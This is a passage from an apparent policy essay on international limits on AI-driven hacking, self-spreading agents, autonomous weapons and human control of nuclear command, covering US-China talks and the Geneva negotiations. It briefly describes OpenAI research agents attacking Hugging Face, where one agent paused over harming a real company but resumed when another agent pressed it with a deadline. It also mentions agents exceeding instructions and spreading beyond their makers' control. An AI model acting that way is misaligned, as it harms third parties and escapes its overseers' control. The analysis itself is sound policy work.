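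A rule about targets would not cover every attack that harms a hospital. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which spread to computers with a particular flaw, disrupted about a third of the public health trusts in England, although its makers do not seem to have chosen them. AI may also increase the number of attackers who can do serious damage. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) says that American models such as ChatGPT have greatly strengthened Iranian hacking. The result on Cooling Tower suggests that models are gaining the skills to attack industrial sites too, though nobody has shown that they would succeed against a working power station.

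**Spreading agents.** The Global Call for AI Red Lines suggests a ban on systems that copy themselves without human permission. But permission is a poor test for a treaty, because an investigator who finds a copy on a hospital's computer can't tell whether an officer approved it. It is also unclear whether one order would cover the whole operation or each new computer would need its own.

A clearer rule would forbid anyone from letting an agent spread to computers without their owners' consent, no matter who else authorized it. Companies could still let defensive agents move around their own networks. A security firm that found an uninvited agent on a customer's machine would have evidence of a violation without knowing anyone's intent. Intelligence agencies would object because they would lose a tool. The rule would also cover companies' accidental violations. The Hugging Face incident suggests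 that it should, because otherwise a government could describe any deliberate attack as an accident.

**Release of powerful models.** OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing its Critical rating (*Safety overview*, 2026). At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. OpenAI has other safeguards that may stop some of the requests Astra fails to refuse. A ban on releasing models rated Critical would have kept Astra off the market. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

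Licensing is more realistic than a ban. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants qualified outsiders to test any model built with more than a certain amount of computing. The government could then block the model's release if the risks were unacceptable. GCSP suggests that the threshold could be between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ calculations in training. A computing threshold is easy to define, but computing is only a rough guide to hacking ability. For example, AISI saw Mythos Preview's success rate double within about a month when it tested a newer version of the same model. The United States has not gone as far as Amodei wants. A presidential order of June 2026 rejects compulsory licensing and calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release.

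Controls on release would also not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had built for internal research. Rules on reporting accidents would cover internal models, and GCSP suggests a deadline of about 72 hours. But OpenAI would have met that deadline, since it announced its role two days after its first security alert. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report, so rules on monitoring agents during tests would have helped more.

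### Human authority, a shared definition and a hotline

In September 2026, the American expert Melanie Sisson, of Brookings, and the Chinese expert Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* for limiting military uses of AI. Both were members of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

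Sisson proposed that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. She argues that an AI system may malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim may not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang would forbid AI systems from attacking nuclear command on their own or deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also wants protection for energy, finance and health care.

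Sisson's rule is narrower than a ban on attacking these targets, since a human commander could still order an attack. This makes the rule easier to accept but harder to check, because the victim can see that its early-warning system has failed but not whether a human approved the operation. A complete ban on attacking nuclear command would require armed forces to give up more, but it would avoid this problem. Lamberth and Scharre's work on older weapons also suggests that complete bans are easier to keep in war.

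Human approval may also mean very little. At a hearing in Congress in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She was talking about AI that recommends targets for strikes, where the person in charge may lack the time or information to question a recommendation. The problem is probably worse for cyber attacks, which can be over before anyone has read the request for approval.

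Jiang's second proposal addresses this by having both countries agree on what "meaningful human control" is, so that they can't use the same words for different amounts of machine autonomy. The dialogue had already produced separate American and Chinese lists of AI terms so that each side would understand what the other meant (Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one). A useful definition would have to specify how much time and information the person needs before approving. It might also require records that someone could check afterwards, though neither country is likely to show them to the other.

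At present the United States would give up little by making this promise. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says a human checks all the work of its AI agents. He also expects to let the agents do more alone as they prove reliable. If states give up only what they can do without, they would find it easier to make this promise now than after their armed forces come to depend on faster agents.

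Jiang's third proposal is a military hotline for accidents involving AI. He worries that one country's defensive system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Governments could use the hotline to explain that an operation was unauthorised or still under investigation. This could reduce the false alarms that make such agreements fragile, though the hotline would not itself prohibit anything.

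Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts the value of the existing military hotline. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and she says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. In the Hugging Face incident, an American official who picked up the phone between 11 and 19 July could not have explained what had happened, because OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible. A hotline for AI accidents therefore also needs companies that can trace their own agents quickly. In November the two governments were still working out an official channel for such incidents, the subject of the Brookings event *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*.

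### How hacking differs from germs and gas

Gas masks protect soldiers, and testing them takes only small samples of gas. Software defenders, however, have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and finding flaws is also a large part of an attacker's work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that more capable models can help both attackers and defenders. A general-purpose criterion like the one in the biological convention could allow the search for flaws and forbid attacks. But a company that finds a flaw can report it for repair or sell it to a spy agency, and the search looks the same in both cases.

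The effects of hacking are also sometimes easier to limit than those of biological or chemical weapons. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid did not destroy the power stations, and power returned within hours. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, spread to tens of thousands of computers but was built to damage only certain industrial machines, and it wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Anthrax cannot be targeted that precisely. A weapon that can disable a factory without hurting anyone is hard to call inhumane, and armies value it for the same reason. NotPetya is a counterexample, since it spread far beyond Ukraine.

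The most serious difference for a ban is that governments already depend on hacking, whereas the United States had little need for the germ weapons it gave up in 1969. Eubank's command is preparing AI agents to run, defend and attack networks. The army's chief cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said in October 2026 that "we can't shy away from fully embracing the technology", because enemies will use it regardless of the rules. With so many officers already planning to use it, governments can no longer ban all AI hacking in advance, as they did with blinding lasers.

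A prohibition may still be possible for AI agents that spread by themselves, which resemble pathogens more than ordinary hacking does. A human hacker can stop, but an agent that copies itself from one computer to the next and adapts as it goes might continue after its makers wanted it to end. It might also spread back to computers in their own country. Similar risks were among the reasons American officials doubted the value of germ weapons. If those risks apply here too, armed forces have a selfish reason to accept a ban, and campaigners could link it to the old prohibition on spreading disease.

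The Hugging Face incident gives this comparison some support, because both techniques and goals spread from agent to agent. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it should not harm a real company and paused, until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. But an epidemic can keep spreading after the laboratory it came from shuts down, while this attack grew as OpenAI started more agents and wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July.

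Frontier models also need powerful chips, so at present they could not run on an ordinary office computer as NotPetya did. That limit will weaken as smaller models improve. Control over AI agents could improve too. Stuxnet spread widely but damaged little besides its target, and if armed forces learn to build equally selective agents, they will have much less reason to give them up.

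## Whether the leading states will agree: autonomous weapons, nuclear command and US–China talks

Proposals to limit AI-driven hacking have come mostly from scholars and companies. Governments have gone further with autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for thirteen years, and with nuclear launches, which the American and Chinese leaders have agreed to keep under human control. If stigma leads to bans, we would expect states to be moving towards a ban on autonomous weapons, but if the sceptics are right, we would expect states to promise human control of nuclear launches while resisting limits on autonomous weapons.

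### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

In 2013 Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN Human Rights Council, warned governments about machines that choose whom to kill. Later that year members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which contains the ban on blinding lasers, agreed to discuss the subject. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. By 2019 the group had agreed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

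Attempts to go further failed. A review conference in December 2021 did not start negotiations. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, suggested this might be a good thing. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that CCW members responded by giving the experts until 2026 just to draft elements of an "instrument", which might not be binding.

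The most popular proposal has two tiers: states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use the rest. They disagree about which weapons to prohibit. In the version Bruun and colleagues describe, the prohibition covers weapons that armies cannot use in compliance with the laws of war. Using such weapons is already illegal, so the prohibition would place few new limits on armies. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly or behave unpredictably. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. Under the Red Cross proposal, a ship could keep a gun that shoots down missiles, but an army could not send out a drone that hunts for soldiers on its own.

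States do not even agree on how to define an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets, to exclude ordinary guided missiles. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which other governments thought might leave a loophole for weapons that only injure. In a 2022 paper, China called a weapon unacceptable only if it was lethal, worked without any human involvement, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and evolved beyond its makers' expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China could support banning it without giving anything up.

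By 2025 most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia called the phrase too subjective, and the United States said the laws of war did not require such control. If the laws of war do not require it, each government can decide how much control its soldiers need over autonomous weapons.

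### The arguments for and against a ban

The main disagreement is over how much a person must decide. A commander might choose the area, the time and the type of target, then let the weapon find the individual targets. Many armies would consider that enough control. The Red Cross objects that the commander may not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when. It also thinks leaving such decisions to a machine is wrong in itself, and warns that armed groups and criminals will get the weapons too.

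One military argument against a ban is that some attacks come too fast for people to respond. For decades, warships have carried guns that, once switched on, fire at incoming missiles by themselves. Another argument comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio signals that control drones, so a drone that can complete its attack without a signal is more likely to succeed. A government that gave up such drones would also struggle to tell whether its enemy had done the same, since a software update can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one.

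Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. In 2018 the United States told the other delegations that greater accuracy could reduce accidental deaths, and a machine does not shoot out of fear or revenge. The Red Cross replies that wars fought with the most advanced technology have still caused widespread devastation. Neither argument settles the matter, because there is no good public evidence on whether a machine would harm fewer civilians than a person in the same attack.

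The United States and China are both preparing to use more autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI has moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield, according to the Straits Times. His example was AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

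The Red Cross cites the ban on blinding lasers as proof that early action works, but the comparison is weak. No army had brought the lasers into general service, whereas the Red Cross itself says that autonomous weapons are already spreading fast. The lasers also caused a distinctive and terrible injury, while a soldier killed by an autonomous drone dies in much the same way as one killed by a piloted drone. Campaigners therefore have to persuade people that it is wrong for a machine to make the decision to kill, even when the injury is ordinary. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* suggests appealing to human dignity, but that may not arouse disgust as easily as blindness did.

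### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The number of CCW members supporting negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025 to 70 of 128 a year later. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts 76 supporting states, including non-members. But the CCW decides by consensus, as the biological weapons talks do, so a majority cannot start negotiations there.

In September 2026 the experts adopted a report that said armies need human control and judgment to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the report by cutting references to design, development and ethics, and to whether the weapons are predictable and traceable. Traceability might have mattered a great deal, because records of what a weapon did and what its operator ordered would be some of the only evidence that a person had really been in control.

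Russia blocked the agenda when the review conference opened on 16 November. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes similar tactics two years earlier, when Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless they restricted observers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Most members supported the proposal early in the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from delegates' talk in the corridors.

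By Thursday evening delegates had proposed alternatives to every important word. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", but few people seemed to understand the term. At about two on Saturday morning the text still committed members to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer said the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were out of the text. Members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

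The Swiss chairman, Julien Thoeni, called this a "concrete result" that would help states decide which weapons to ban, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). But Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the biological weapons talks, complained that "diplomats are very slow," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

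Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for the result, whereas campaigners mostly blamed Russia, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Under the consensus rule, Russia's refusal was enough to defeat the final wording, so it is hard to know how strongly the Americans opposed it. Still, the countries that resisted binding rules include leading developers of the weapons, as the sceptics predicted. The talks provide less evidence about detection, because members never got far enough to argue about inspectors.

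### Leaving the room, as with land mines

States that want a treaty can negotiate it outside the CCW. In May 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on land mines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. Norway led a similar process for cluster munitions ten years later.

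More than a third of the world's governments now want to negotiate on autonomous weapons. A cascade would be close if Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point depended only on numbers, but supporting negotiations is easier than giving up a weapon, and the 42 members that called for them in 2025 did not say the result should be binding. The mine campaign also had a treaty for governments to sign and a date for signing it.

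Governments have two other options. A majority of CCW members can call a conference on a new protocol, but members usually insist on consensus, which could block the result there too. The UN General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote. In late 2025 more than 150 states voted there for a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), it urged the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation". Most governments still preferred the CCW at the time, but the failure in November may change some minds.

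The effect of a treaty without the great powers is harder to judge. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban. American forces nonetheless largely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991, which suggests that the norm affected even a country that rejected the treaty. But Russia has laid mines across much of eastern and southern Ukraine, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine.

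Countries close to Russia then began to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Their governments said they needed every available means of defending their borders against an enemy that had never accepted the ban. They also promised to keep obeying the laws of war, so they still felt they had to justify leaving. This is strong evidence for the sceptics, because the governments left when invasion became more likely, even though the mines were as cruel as before.

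If those five countries joined a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, they would again be accepting limits that Russia had not. Finland joined the 2025 call for negotiations within the CCW, where Russia would have to accept the same rules, but it may be much less willing to sign a treaty that leaves Russia out. Such a treaty could still discourage exports and investment in its member countries, as the mine ban did, but it would do little to protect soldiers from a non-member's drones.

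### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither wanted to let a computer launch them, so neither gave up anything he valued. They set out no way to check compliance, which would be very hard to do because neither country would let the other inspect its command system.

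The Biden–Xi statement also covers only the last step before a launch, so it does not rule out using AI to assess warnings of an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors. An AI system in his place could have passed the alarm on as real. A human leader would still have decided whether to launch, but based on a false report and with only minutes to question it.

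In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep humans involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear weapons, which arguably covers Petrov's job. The sentence China accepted two years later leaves armed forces much freer to use AI in early warning, where they are more likely to want it. Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in 2026 that the United States and China both show signs of bringing AI deeper into nuclear and related systems, though she also considers their agreement important.

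A promise that both governments would have kept anyway can still be useful. It gives officials in both countries a reason to reject a proposal for automatic launch, and a later government would have to explain why it was abandoning the rule. But it is weak evidence that either government would accept limits on something it wants.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed since

Presidents Trump and Xi took up the subject again in 2026. In May the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP. In September the leaders agreed at the White House to establish a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, by the White House's account, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".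 Xi asked for safeguards at the summit, but Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit as Trump resists curbs* (2026).

Bessent described the new dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would reduce accidents but would not prohibit any use of AI.

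The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced something closer to a prohibition. He told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him saying that no major operation should begin without a person involved.

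These versions differ greatly. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing which soldier to attack, while a rule about major operations would cover the order to invade but not the drone's choice. China's official account is vaguer still. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

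Less than a day after Bessent's interview, the Geneva conference dropped the word "negotiate" from its text on autonomous weapons. The Shenzhen understanding did not specify which weapons it covered, so the United States could welcome human control there while resisting a binding rule on it in Geneva. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. That may be why the two countries could reach it, but it also suggests neither leader gave up an advantage.

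At home, Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force and does not apply to foreign governments or their armed forces. Better controls inside these companies might still prevent some accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

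Campaigners had wanted governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. By early December, governments had the Shenzhen understanding, the incident channel and two more years of talks in Geneva, none of which is a binding international prohibition. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who would lose access

Even if the United States and China agreed on rules for AI models, many poorer countries might see the rules as a way to keep the technology to a few countries. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. She told the journalist Goldberg that some developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to block their access to AI, and compared it to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

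That treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let five countries keep nuclear weapons while every other member promised never to get them. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. All five still have the weapons. A limit on powerful AI models could create a similar division, because the countries that already have such models would set the threshold and decide who may cross it. China also warns that safety should not become an excuse for technological barriers, though it would help set the threshold.

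The objection is much weaker for autonomous weapons. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven states that proposed negotiations, and the sponsors of a 2023 draft treaty included Nigeria, Sierra Leone and the Philippines. These countries have more reason to fear autonomous weapons than to expect a lead in making them, and a ban on use would bind rich and poor countries equally. Dwan thinks governments have recently moved closer together on AI safety in general. A promise of access to models for medicine and research might help where the objection is stronger, but such promises are probably hard to write, judging by the long dispute over trade in biological materials.

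### Whether one power could go first

A great power can sometimes start a ban by giving up a weapon first, as President Nixon did with biological weapons. Something somewhat similar has happened with nuclear command, since the United States, Britain and France made their promise in 2022, before China made its own. But Bessent described the latest understanding as one between Trump and Xi, although President Putin also met both leaders on that trip. Russia has the other very large nuclear arsenal, so its agreement would matter more than that of dozens of states without nuclear weapons.

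A great power is unlikely to renounce autonomous weapons first and prompt others to follow. When Nixon renounced germ weapons, his officials saw little need for them, whereas Hegseth is creating a military command for autonomous weapons. Nixon also had stocks to destroy, while a government that gave up autonomous attacks would mostly be promising not to use certain software.

Smaller producers have a better chance of leading other countries to give up a weapon, as Britain and France may have done with land mines. France and Germany both make advanced weapons and signed the 2025 call for negotiations. If they renounced autonomous weapons that target people, other European countries might follow, and campaigners would have a more persuasive example to cite than another UN resolution. But Britain and France gave up their mines when they expected little danger from Russia, while France and Germany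 are now rearming against it.
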